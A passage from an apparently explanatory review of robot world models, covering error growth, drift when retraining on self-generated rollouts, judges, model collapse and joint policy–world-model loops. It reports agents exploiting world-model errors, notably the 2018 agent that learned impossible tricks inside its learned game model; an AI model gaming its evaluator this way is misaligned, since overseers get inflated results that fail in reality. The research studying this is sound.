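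Another of Bao's tests shows errors growing much as the bound describes. A small displacement of the latent state became 6.3 times as large after 40 steps, or about 4.7% growth per step. A displacement ten times larger grew by a factor of only 1.9, as expected if errors can't grow far beyond the normal range of states. Growth in the latent state didn't always affect the images much. Along the leading latent direction, the small displacement hardly changed the prediction error.

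The study covers one simple system with no contacts or actions, three trained models per condition, and training runs of at most 30 minutes. Bao also fitted the energy-like quantity on the same 52 videos used to measure the improvement, so the gain of about 3% may be smaller on new videos. Bao tested the random constraints on those videos too, but did not fit them to the data.

Even if the result holds more widely, this correction wouldn't work directly on the sliding block. Friction steadily removes the block's energy, so holding the energy at its starting value would introduce the same error as in Chen and Zhu's example. The correction would have to lower the energy at the right rate, which requires knowing the friction.

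## What happens when a model is retrained on its own rollouts

Retraining a model on its own rollouts can make their errors permanent. If an engineer adds rollouts to the training data, the next version of the model learns from its predecessor's mistakes as if they were recordings of real events. The amount of harm depends on whether retraining also uses a judge's verdicts, measurements of what really happened, or no other information.

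### What enters the loop

A self-refinement loop can run without an outside evaluator. In *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026), a video generator revises each video while generating it, using only its own internal signals. The model isn't retrained, so a bad revision can spoil that video but can't cause drift. GenRL, as Chen and Zhu describe it, does train an agent, using only imagined experience, so its mistakes can persist in what the agent learns.

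Other loops add a critic that judges the model's output. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) build such a loop, called SOPHIA, around a video world model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 2 million robot trajectories. A language model expands an instruction into a detailed prompt, WoW generates a video, and a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) acts as the critic. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned this critic on questions about real and generated robot videos, such as whether the action succeeded and whether the contact looked plausible. If the critic rejects the video, another component rewrites the prompt, for example by adding that objects can't pass through solid surfaces, and WoW generates a new video.

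SOPHIA's loop (the S and O stand for "self-optimizing") improves only the prompt and leaves WoW's parameters unchanged, so the original prompt would still produce the original mistakes. Chi and colleagues suggest that rewards from trying the actions on a real robot could also be used to adjust the world model, but the loop they describe doesn't do this.

*Physis-Lang* (2026) uses a critic's feedback to revise the text descriptions that a video model trains on, so the critic does affect the model's parameters. *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by retraining a robot model directly on its own rollouts, using only those that pass two automatic checks.

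WorldEvolver, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses real observations to revise a written memory and leaves all parameters unchanged. After each action, it stores the observation, the action and the next observation. If its prediction was wrong, a language model also writes a general rule based on the mismatch. Each rule's score rises when later observations support it and falls when they contradict it, and the system stops using rules whose score drops to zero.

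The results come from text games, where the model predicts the game's next message. With Google's Gemma-4-26B as the world model, exact matches in the household game ALFWorld rose from 3.6% without the memory to 52.9% with it. When the researchers cleared the memory before every new trajectory, exact matches still reached 43.9%, so most of the gain came within a single trajectory. In the game ScienceWorld, clearing the memory cut exact matches from 51.6% to 20.7%. Part of the improvement is probably only in wording, since an exact match requires the game's own phrases. A measure of similarity in meaning rose less in ALFWorld, from 67.9 to 80.1.

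Even real transitions can be uninformative, because the memory contains only the results of actions the agent chose. If the transitions all came from the controller that exactly cancels the sliding block's friction, none of them would reveal the friction.

Chen and Zhu apply the term "self-evolution" to many kinds of systems. Besides GenRL, their examples include LLM3, which learns from reports of collisions and impossible movements, and DrEureka, which tunes a simulation to match performance in the real world. CARD uses preferences about behaviour, which may improve the agent's objective but don't measure friction. RoboGen invents new tasks and simulated environments. Chen and Zhu warn about drift only in "unconstrained" self-evolution, but they don't say which of these systems are unconstrained. The warning fits GenRL reasonably well but hardly fits DrEureka, where real-world performance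 informs every round.

### Why rollouts alone can't show which law holds

Suppose the recordings, D, leave two possibilities open: the block's friction is 0.01 or it is 0.02. An engineer fits a model to D and generates a set of rollouts, R. According to Bayes' rule, the odds between the two possibilities should then change as follows:

odds after R = odds after D × P(R | D, k = 0.02) / P(R | D, k = 0.01)

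The computer produces R from the fitted model and some random numbers, and the fitted model depends only on D. The real table has no influence on R except through D. Once D is fixed, R is therefore equally probable whichever friction the table has, the fraction equals 1, and the odds stay where they were. Ten million rollouts are no better than ten. (Information theorists know the general result as the data-processing inequality.)

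For this argument, D must include everything that shaped the model, such as videos from earlier training and any physics that engineers built into its structure. The argument concerns what someone could learn from D in principle, and real models leave much of that unlearned. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) reports that networks trained to imitate a numerical solver for physical equations can become more accurate than that solver. The extra accuracy can't have come from the solver's outputs alone. It presumably comes from the network's structure, which can favour smooth or simple solutions that happen to be closer to the truth.

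Retraining on unselected rollouts doesn't push the friction in any direction. If the model has k = 0.01, its rollouts have a friction of 0.01, and an unbiased fit to them gives 0.01 again, plus or minus random error. Chen and Zhu write that self-evolution can amplify a model's errors. For an error to grow steadily, though, something in the loop has to push it the same way every round, and the judge is an obvious candidate.

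### What the judge knows

A judge can add new information, which is the natural reply to the argument about D. If the judge has seen real blocks slide on this table, its verdicts depend on the real friction, so a model trained on the rollouts it approves can learn about that friction indirectly.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeatedly retrained a generator of handwritten digits on its own images. They first trained it on 500 real images. Then, 40 times, they had it generate new images, kept the 10% that a judge rated most realistic, and retrained it on those. With the strongest judge, which had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. This was close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without a judge, the images deteriorated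 badly. With judges trained on less real data, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

The judge doesn't have to be very good if its mistakes are random. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on another model's arithmetic solutions, some of which were wrong. Without a judge, even 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that generated them. Selecting solutions with a perfect judge nearly doubled the accuracy. The break-even point was about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect judge.

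A judge's systematic mistakes, however, can carry over to the model. Yi and colleagues analyse linear regression, which covers the sliding block's law. Their judge has a belief about the true parameter and accepts any generated data point within a certain tolerance of what that belief predicts. They prove that, with enough accepted data in each round, the model converges to the centre of the judge's beliefs. The tolerance affects how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

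Suppose the block loses 2% of its speed per step, but a judge uses an estimate of 1% and accepts any predicted reading within 0.09 of the speed that estimate gives. From a speed of 1, a correct model predicts readings around 0.98 with a noise of 0.1, and 63% of them pass. The judge rejects low readings slightly more often than high ones, so the accepted readings average 0.988. Retraining on them lowers the model's friction from 0.02 to about 0.012 after one round and 0.011 after two, even though the judge accepted most of the model's output. A judge centred on the true value would instead raise a model's friction from 0.01 to about 0.018 in one round.

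So it matters which physical errors the available judges can detect. *VeriPhy* (2026) presents a judge that lists what a prompt physically requires before it examines the video. In 149 clips where people had marked 304 defects, it found 228 of them, compared with 164 for an earlier method. This test includes only defects that people noticed in the videos. A viewer can't tell from a clip whether a block slides too far across a table they have never touched, so a judge can do well on this test and still miss a wrong friction coefficient.

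*PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge access to a physics simulator. A language model turns a request into a simulated scene, a video generator makes the result look realistic, and the system checks both stages before it accepts the video. This produced 100,000 accepted videos. When people checked a random sample, they judged the videos physically correct and faithful to the simulated motion 83% of the time. The effect of the other 17% on a retrained model would depend on whether the errors are mostly in the same direction. If half of them showed too much friction and half too little, they would mostly cancel out.

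A simulator can compute how friction slows a sliding block, but it must be given the friction of the particular table. In PhysLoop, the language model fills in such details when the request doesn't specify them, and its choices can be sensible but wrong for the robot's actual kitchen.

### How selection can remove friction

A judge can also remove friction from the model without evaluating friction itself. Suppose the task is to slide the block to the far end of the table with a single push, and the judge keeps the rollouts in which the block travels furthest. The model is probabilistic, and each rollout draws its own friction value from a bell curve centred on the learned value, with a standard deviation of 0.005. This setup is plausible because Chi and colleagues describe WoW's understanding of physics as a distribution of plausible outcomes, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

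Blocks with less friction travel further, so if the judge keeps the half of the rollouts in which the block travels furthest, it keeps the half with the lowest friction. The average of the lower half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations below the centre. The kept rollouts therefore have an average friction of 0.02 − 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.016, and the next model learns this value.

Chen and Zhu describe friction being forgotten to reduce prediction error, which fits this loop much better than it fits real recordings. The new training data contain less friction, so the model with k = 0.016 predicts them better than the correct model would. The problem would therefore not show up in the training loss.

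How far the friction falls in later rounds depends on the spread of the rollouts. The half that the judge keeps has a standard deviation of only about 0.003. If the next model learns this narrower spread, each drop is about 60% of the one before, and the friction levels off near 0.010. The model then has half the true friction and almost no uncertainty about it. If something restores the original spread in every round, such as a fixed amount of randomness in how the model generates rollouts, the friction keeps falling by 0.004 per round and reaches zero after five rounds. Engineers often restore variety on purpose to stop a model's outputs from becoming too similar, which in this case would make the friction fall further.

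Real recordings limit the damage. Suppose they make up a share α of each round's training data and cover the same speeds as the rollouts. Then

new k = α × 0.02 + (1 − α) × (k − 0.004)

The friction stops changing when the new k equals the old one, which happens at

k = 0.02 − 0.004 × (1 − α)/α

When half the training data are real, the friction settles at 0.016. It settles at 0.004 when one fifth are real, and at zero when one sixth are. In each round, the judge still pushes the model away from the true friction and the real data pull it back, so the model settles where the two effects balance.

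The engineer can instead add each round's selected rollouts to a growing pool that includes the original recordings. If each batch is as large as the original set, the friction takes about 226 rounds to reach zero.

| Training data in each round | Friction after 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected rollouts, spread restored | 0.016 | 0 | Below zero |
| Selected rollouts, spread not restored | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
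| One fifth real, the rest selected rollouts | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Half real, half selected rollouts | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Everything so far, including the recordings | 0.018 | 0.014 | Zero after about 226 rounds |
| Unselected rollouts with noisy readings | 0.030 | 0.068 | Keeps rising |

(The mixed and accumulated cases assume that the spread is restored. A friction below zero would mean that the block speeds up by itself, which even a careless judge ought to notice.)

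The last row has no judge. It repeats the error of fitting a law to noisy readings as though they were true speeds, which divides the fraction of speed that the block keeps by 1.01. If every round makes this error with the same noise in its rollouts, and the typical speed stays the same, that fraction falls to 0.98/1.01⁵, or about 0.932, after five rounds. The friction is then 0.068, more than three times the true value. If the pushes stay the same instead of the typical speed, the extra friction slows the block, the noise becomes larger relative to the speed, and the friction reaches about 0.13.

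Retraining on rollouts can therefore make a model overestimate friction just as easily as underestimate it, depending on the direction of the bias.

### Model collapse, and why bias is worse than noise

The closest established theory concerns model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate as they train on generated data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the phenomenon and showed it in several kinds of model. Ott (2025) recounts in the thesis *Context Collapse* that rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks stable, and the range of outputs narrows later. A wet floor might be one such rare pattern for a household robot's world model.

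*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of model collapse: each round uses a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training is imperfect. The basic theory isolates the effect of finite samples by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to n samples drawn from the previous one. If each round discards the old data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the mean drifts at random.

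With 200 rollouts per round and a spread of 0.005, this random error changes the block's friction by about 0.0004 per round. These changes partly cancel, so they typically total 0.0008 after five rounds, whereas selection lowered the friction by 0.02 over the same five rounds.

In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the original data and all the later generated data prevents this kind of collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the result for the bell curve. The variance settles, on average, at a fraction

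sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value, which is about 99% when n = 200. Ott proves that discarding old data can also be safe, provided each new batch is sufficiently larger than the last.

The reason accumulation works so well against random error, and so poorly against bias, comes down to two sums. After t rounds, the newest batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so an error in that batch moves the fit by only that fraction. Independent random errors partly cancel, and their variances add up in proportion to

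1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 0.645, however many rounds there are. A constant bias doesn't cancel. Its contributions add up as

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

and this sum grows without limit, though very slowly. For the block, it has to reach 0.02/0.004 = 5 to remove all the friction, which is where the 226 rounds come from. A developer who retrained once a month would need almost 19 years, so accumulation might look good enough in practice. But most of the damage comes early, and half of the friction is gone after 18 rounds.

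Qiao and colleagues prove a more general version. If a judge always favours samples close to some target, the average of the accumulated data moves all the way to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the real data stay in the pool. The variance drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Their proof assumes bell-shaped distributions and a starting point not too far from the target. They are mainly concerned about hospitals and banks that can check generated data only against their own unrepresentative records. A robotics company would have the same problem if its judge had been trained only on data from dry floors. The judge would reject good rollouts of wet floors as unrealistic, and the model would gradually stop generating them.

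Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study loops that mix in real data every round, with the generated data given a weight λ relative to the real data. For a single model with no judge, the best fit to the real data remains a resting point of the loop under their assumptions, and a small enough λ ensures that the model returns to it after a small disturbance. Selection moves the resting point. In their notation, the block's friction settles at 0.02 − 0.004λ, so the loop can be stable and still converge to the wrong law, and a developer might mistake the settled parameters for success.

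Bias can also come from the type of model. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images or video by gradually removing noise and underlie many video world models. It finds that even a perfectly trained diffusion model produces a slightly blurred version of its training distribution, and that the blur recurs in every round. If such a model generated pairs of consecutive speeds for the block, a blur of 0.1 in each speed would have the same effect on the fitted friction as the sensor noise in the table. A blur of 0.01 would raise the friction by only about 0.0001 per round.

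Collapse is irreversible inside a closed loop, since rollouts can't restore what the model has lost. But an engineer who has kept the original recordings can train a new model on them, so Xie and Hu's statement that collapse is generally considered irreversible is too pessimistic in that case.

### Has anyone measured this drift?

Apparently nobody has measured how well a world model follows the law of friction, or any other physical law, over successive rounds of retraining. The experiments on model collapse mostly use digits, photographs and text. PhysLoop has most of the components of a self-improvement loop, but Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuning a model on PhysLoop's videos as the next step. WoW and WorldEvolver don't change their models' parameters.

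EVO-WAM comes closest. Its model predicts future video together with the robot's actions, so it is both a policy and a world model. Zhou and colleagues had it generate 2,800 rollouts per round on seven simulated tasks that were absent from its training. A vision-language model checked whether each video showed the task being completed. An inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from video, then checked whether the motion matched the proposed actions. The researchers trained the model on the rollouts that passed, along with its original data, and repeated this for four rounds. With NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 as the starting model, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 68.0%. On three tasks with a real robot, successes rose from 6 to 23 out of 30 trials.

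Success depended heavily on the judge. After four rounds, the success rate was 43.7% with the vision-language model alone, 68.0% with the inverse dynamics model added, and 72.7% with a judge that ran the actions in the task's simulator, which gives the correct outcome. The inverse dynamics model was trained on 43 tasks that the robot model had already trained on, so it probably added little new information about the world, although its own pretraining may have contributed some. It seems to have helped the robot model make better use of the information it already had, which is consistent with the argument about D.

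Zhou and colleagues also compared keeping all the accepted rollouts with keeping only the latest round's:

| Rollouts kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 26.9% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| All rounds | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |

The decline from 60.5% to 53.6% is too large to be explained by chance variation across the 1,400 test trials, but some of it could be due to chance in training, since there was only one series of training runs. The decline resembles the reversal after early gains that Yi and colleagues predict when the judge is imperfect, but a loss of variety in the rollouts would explain it equally well.

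These figures don't measure how accurately the model predicts physics. A robot can succeed more often because it chooses better actions, even if its predictions of what those actions cause have become worse. EVO-WAM's predictions may have worsened, because it trains on rollouts selected for success. The same selection makes a weak grip look reliable in recorded data. The inverse dynamics model may not detect the problem, since a robot's arm can move in much the same way whether or not the apple slips.

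Researchers could check this with the models EVO-WAM has already produced. They would give the model from each round the same set of actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly, and count how often it predicts success. If that count and the success rate both rose from round to round, that would be the first direct evidence of the kind of drift Chen and Zhu describe.

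## Improving a policy and its world model together

Engineers often improve a robot's policy and its world model in the same loop. They train the policy inside the model, then retrain the model on recordings of the policy's real-world attempts. Including a policy in the loop adds a risk, because training it is a search for actions that score well in the model, and some actions score well only because the model is wrong.

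### How the loop works

Each round has three steps:

1. The policy trains in the world model and learns to repeat actions with good predicted outcomes, including outcomes that the model gets wrong in the policy's favour.
2. The robot runs the new policy in the real world and records what happens.
3. The recordings go into the world model's training data. They cover different states and actions from the earlier recordings, because the policy has changed.

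Model exploitation is the part of the policy's gain in the model that doesn't carry over to reality. If the model's overestimate is the policy's success rate in the model minus its real success rate, then

real gain = gain in the model − growth in the overestimate

Suppose a policy's success rate rises from 50% to 90% in the world model, but only from 45% to 55% in reality. The overestimate has grown from 5 points to 35, so 30 of the 40 points gained in the model come from exploiting its errors.

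A policy can choose actions that its world model overvalues even if the model isn't optimistic on average. Suppose a policy chooses among 10 equally good actions, and the model's error in valuing each one is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The action that looks best is then overvalued by 0.15 on average. With 1,000 actions, the average overvaluation is 0.32, so a more thorough search finds larger errors.

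The real recordings can correct such errors. Suppose part of the sliding block's table has a rubber mat that hardly appears in the original data, and the policy's task is to get the block across as fast as possible. The mat's true friction is 0.04, but the model has learned 0.01. It predicts that the block keeps 61% of its speed after a second on the mat, compared with 36% on the bare table, so the policy learns to use the mat. In the first real attempts, the block keeps only 13%. Retraining then corrects the model, and the policy goes back to the bare table.

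If the mat's true friction is 0.01 and the model has learned 0.04, the policy avoids the mat, so the robot records no data there that would correct the model. The loop therefore tends to correct optimistic errors and leave pessimistic ones in place, unless something makes the robot explore.

An improving policy can also make the recordings less informative. A policy that learns to hold the block at a constant speed makes the same pushes as the controller that hides friction. If the loop kept only the newest recordings, weight decay could erase what the model had learned about friction.

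### Two early examples

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge monsters' fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. Their paper, *World Models*, reports that the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. It could also put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. With the model's randomness set very low, the agent survived almost 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, roughly as long as an agent that moved at random. More randomness made these tricks unreliable. At the best setting, the agent survived about 900 steps in the model and 1,100 in the real game.

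The model had learned a false rule about what the agent's movements cause, which fits the definition of causal hallucination. Repeated refinement didn't produce the error, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained the model only once, on recordings of random play, and kept it fixed while the agent learned to exploit it.

Taher Jafferjee and colleagues described a different route to the same kind of failure in *Hallucinating Value* (2020). Many agents learn a value V(s) for each state s, an estimate of the total reward that will follow it. They update this estimate using the state that comes next:

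V(s) ← r + γ·V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and s′ is the next state. If the model predicts an s′ that can't occur, the agent never visits it, so real experience never corrects V(s′). Suppose V(s′) is 10, while the true next state has a value of 2. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, V(s) becomes 9.9 instead of 1.98, and the agent heads for s.

Jafferjee and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna, a method that learns from a mixture of real and simulated experience. Three updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states, and one did not. The results supported their hypothesis that the values of invented states mislead the agent. Omitting friction from the model would usually cause a different problem, because the agent may know the value of each predicted speed quite accurately but be wrong about which speed will follow.

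### How models respond to a policy's actions

A policy in training tries many actions that a skilled demonstrator wouldn't choose. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well world models predict the results of actions, including ones like these. Its benchmark, WorldEcho, contains 1,750 action sequences for a simulated two-armed robot. They consist of expert demonstrations, expert actions applied from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from learned policies, and samples from the whole range of feasible actions. A conventional simulator replays each sequence from the same starting state as the world model to provide the correct outcome.

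The benchmark then compares the path of the robot's hands in the generated video with their path in the simulator. Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on the other actions. Their error rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cm, on a measure that combines position and rotation, and their videos contained more broken or missing arms. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the overall error of all six by 19% to 48%, on a score that also penalises broken videos.

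WorldEcho measures whether the arms go where the actions send them. A model could therefore score perfectly and still get the friction between a gripper and an apple wrong.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also examined task outcomes, comparing how the same policies failed in a reference environment and in world models. On 20 simulated tasks, the frequencies of planning and execution failures in seven world models differed from those in the reference environment by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. A second run of the simulator differed from the first by 6.1 points.

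Errors of this kind could direct a policy's training to the wrong part of a task. On a task that involved arranging blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of the simulator's episodes and failed to place it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed at the grasp in 6% of episodes and at the placement in 46%. A policy trained in DreamDojo might therefore get little useful feedback on the grasp, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by training any policies.

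They also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply from one scene to the other. The seven models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0% in the simulator. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an increase.

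The figure of 400 out of 420 probably makes the models look less sensitive to changes than they are. A model whose boundary between success and failure is as sharp as the real one, but slightly misplaced, would show little change across the chosen pair and a large change just outside it. A policy could still exploit the misplaced boundary, because the model would predict success in conditions where the real robot fails.

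### Training on rollouts that look successful

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the full loop on a real robot arm with five kinds of task, including opening a book and scooping peanuts into a bowl. They started with Ctrl-World, a world model trained on the DROID recordings, and π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In each round, the robot attempts the tasks, and its successes and failures join the original DROID recordings in the world model's training data. The policy then acts in the updated model, starting from real scenes. A vision-language model, which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the outcomes of real attempts, selects the rollouts that look successful. Finally, the policy trains to imitate these rollouts and the real successes.

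The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and Guo and colleagues attribute an 11.6% improvement to the world model's synthetic rollouts. If that figure is also in percentage points, most of the gain (27.6 points) came from real attempts.

Chen and colleagues reproduced this loop in simulation and got a much worse result. They used Ctrl-World with a different policy, on a task that involves rotating a QR code. The success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. Each stage was tested on 100 episodes, so chance in the testing can't explain such a fall. The loop included fresh recordings from the simulator, which stood in for the real world, so correct data don't guarantee improvement. The result doesn't refute VLAW, since the policy and task were different.

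Chen and colleagues traced the problem to imagined rollouts that were visibly broken or that didn't follow the policy's actions. In an example from another task, emptying a small bin into a larger one, the robot failed to pick up the small bin in the simulator, but the world model showed it lifting the bin and pouring out the contents. Selecting rollouts by apparent success would have kept this one and trained the policy to repeat actions that fail.

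A simple calculation suggests why the decline might speed up. Suppose the model shows every real success correctly but also shows 30% of failures as successes. About 17% of the apparent successes are false when the policy's real success rate is 59%, 26% when it is 46%, and 65% when it is 14%. A worse policy therefore produces worse training data, which can make the next policy worse again. The 30% is invented, but any constant rate of false successes produces the same feedback.

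### A model that responds better to actions

Chen and colleagues then changed the loop and compared Ctrl-World with their own model, WorldSync. They trained WorldSync on a wide range of simulated actions, along with some real demonstrations, and gave it an extra task of predicting the movement of the robot's hands. They also used pairs of recordings that begin in the same state but continue with different actions, A and B. In simplified form, the loss for a pair is

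‖(predicted outcome of A − predicted outcome of B) − (true outcome of A − true outcome of B)‖²

The paired loss trains the model on the effect of changing the action. For the sliding block, suppose action A is a push of 0.02 and action B is no push, both from a speed of 1. The true next speeds are 1 and 0.98, so the difference is 0.02. A model in which neither friction nor pushing has any effect fits the recordings of the controller whose pushes cancel friction, but it predicts a difference of zero, so the paired loss penalizes it. Friction cancels out of the difference, so the model learns the effect of a push from the paired loss. It can then learn the friction from the ordinary prediction loss.

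In a test on ten tasks, adding the paired loss reduced the error by 19% compared with using the wider data alone. Such pairs are easy to collect in a simulator, which can return to exactly the same state, but a real robot generally can't do that.

The new loop also filtered the imagined rollouts more strictly. One filter removed rollouts with too little apparent progress, and another compared the motion in the video with the policy's actions. On the bin task, each model generated 3,000 rollouts per round, and 10.8% to 18.4% passed both filters. More of WorldSync's rollouts passed, but this is weak evidence that they were more accurate, because the second filter compares each rollout's rotation error with the median of its own batch. A batch with larger errors therefore has a looser threshold.

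The researchers also ran the loop on three real robots. These are the success rates, with 25 trials behind each figure:

| Task | Before | After training with Ctrl-World | After training with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The results for single tasks are unreliable because there were so few trials. In the pen task, successes fell from 18 to 16 with Ctrl-World, which could easily be chance. The largest difference between the two models, 16 successes against 22 in the same task, would occur about one time in ten if the two policies were equally good.

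The four tasks combined give stronger evidence. The policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials before the loop, 61 after training with Ctrl-World, and 78 after training with WorldSync. The gap between 61 and 78 is about 2.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the gap), so luck in the trials probably doesn't explain it. But this calculation doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and the study doesn't report repeated runs.

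It's also unclear which feature of WorldSync helped. This Ctrl-World had trained only on expert demonstrations, and the two models also differ in architecture and training loss. Chen and colleagues point out that imagined rollouts can improve a policy simply by adding visual variety, even if the world model responds to actions inaccurately.

### Correcting the model while the policy trains

*Rollback* tests the value of real data more directly by comparing a world model that keeps learning with one that stays frozen. Its robot pulls wooden blocks from a tower, tosses a ball into a bucket, and plays tabletop curling against a person. The policy learns from real attempts and from a search over alternative actions in the world model. The world model trains only on real trajectories, both successful and failed.

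The search makes errors in the model easier to exploit. Suppose the model wrongly leaves the tower standing in 5% of the rollouts where it should fall. If the search tries 12 bad continuations, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look like a success. *Rollback* therefore repeats rollouts before relying on a comparison between actions. This reduces the effect of random errors but can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

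The real robot's results were better on all three tasks when the world model kept learning:

| Task | Trials per policy | Model frozen | Model updated | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting blocks | 150 | 64.67% | 69.33% | 0.9 |
| Tossing a ball | 90 | 26.67% | 40.00% | 1.9 |
| Curling | 135 | 52.59% | 64.44% | 2.0 |

The gap in block extraction is smaller than one standard error, so that success rate alone is weak evidence of the value of updating the model. More convincing evidence from the same task is that the robot's push hit the intended block in 89% of trials with updates and 79% without. Over all three tasks, the robot succeeded in 227 of 375 trials with updates and 192 without, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. As with WorldSync, this calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could matter here because the results differed greatly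 between starting positions. In curling, the policy from the updated model did worse at three of the nine positions.

Freezing the model mostly prevented the policy from improving, but did not make it collapse. The policy went from 25.56% to 26.67% in ball tossing and from 51.11% to 52.59% in curling. It still received real attempts, which may have helped prevent a decline like the one in Chen and colleagues' reproduction of VLAW.

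The judge that classifies imagined rollouts as successes or failures also did well in a small test, with no false positives on 40 rollouts that replayed failed attempts at extracting blocks. But those rollouts came from only eight real attempts and weren't selected for looking successful, so the judge's error rate could be higher on the rollouts that the search selects.

Updating the model also matters in text-based environments. In *COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts how an action will change the environment, and an agent uses the prediction to reconsider the action before taking it. The world model is then trained on the real outcome. When Liu and colleagues froze the world model after its initial training, its score for predicting changes in the household game ALFWorld fell by 26.9% with a smaller language model and 29.1% with a larger one. This supports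 the idea that a model needs new data as the agent's behaviour changes, but the score measures predictions of facts in a text game, not physical dynamics.

### Which part improved?

When the policy and the world model both change in every round, it is hard to tell which has improved. Wang and colleagues warn that a world model can seem to get better because the policy has learned to avoid situations the model handles badly. Suppose the block's model has an average error of 0.05 on the rubber mat and 0.01 on the bare table. A policy that spends half its time on the mat sees an average error of 0.03. If the next policy avoids the mat, the average falls to 0.01, even though the model hasn't changed.

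WoVR and World-VLA-Loop, two other systems from 2026 that Wang and colleagues describe, update both parts in this way. WoVR starts its rollouts from selected keyframes so that errors have less time to build up. World-VLA-Loop predicts the video and the task's success from the same latent state. This is efficient, but the predicted success may be a poor check on the video as a result. If the latent state wrongly places an apple in the gripper, both predictions are likely to be wrong.

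Researchers can separate the two kinds of improvement by testing every version of the world model on the same fixed set of actions, and every version of the policy on a real robot. Most of these studies ran the robot tests. *Rollback* also ran a form of the fixed-action test, replaying recorded actions from 64 curling games in the world model before and after its updates. The average difference in pixel values from the real video fell from 19.5 to 13.0. This drop probably overstates the improvement, because the updated model had trained on those same games.

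These experiments record the robot's success rate, the position of its hands, the type of failure, or the difference between images, but none measures whether a model's physical laws drift over rounds. VLAW, *Rollback* and the WorldSync experiments avoid one likely cause of drift because they train the policy on imagined rollouts but the world model on recordings of what a robot or simulator actually did. Policies generally improved in the loops that fed such recordings back into the world model, although the failed reproduction of VLAW is an important exception. EVO-WAM instead trains a combined policy and world model on its own selected rollouts.

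The curling games come closest to a test of friction. In one, the frozen model moved the second stone into the target area while the real stone was still sliding towards it. The updated model kept the stone outside, as in the recording. A stone could arrive early because friction is too low or because its release speed is too high. Its speed over time would show which, since wrong friction changes how quickly the stone slows down. *Rollback* reports the difference in pixels, which doesn't distinguish the two errors.

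## Detecting a model that has left the laws of physics

As in the sliding block example, a model can be badly wrong about friction even if its rollouts are consistent with one another. Self-consistency checks can catch a disagreement between two parts of a model, such as the encoder and the decoder. Catching a wrong law requires information from outside the model: real recordings, known physics or a new measurement.

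Testing on more data of the same kind may not help either. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, simulated three bodies that attract one another with a force proportional to G², where G is an adjustable constant. They trained a model whose structure wrongly made the force proportional to G. With positive G, as in training, its error as a fraction of the motion's variance was 0.014, compared with 0.013 for a model with the correct structure. Making G negative leaves the true force unchanged, but the wrong model predicted repulsion instead of attraction. Its error rose to 0.343, compared with 0.022 for the correct model.

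### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang looked for warning signs of hallucination inside a model as it runs. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. The recordings include expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed actions and human keyboard play. The simulators are also available, so researchers can collect more data wherever they want it.

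Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10. Its dynamics model produces the next latent state by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps.

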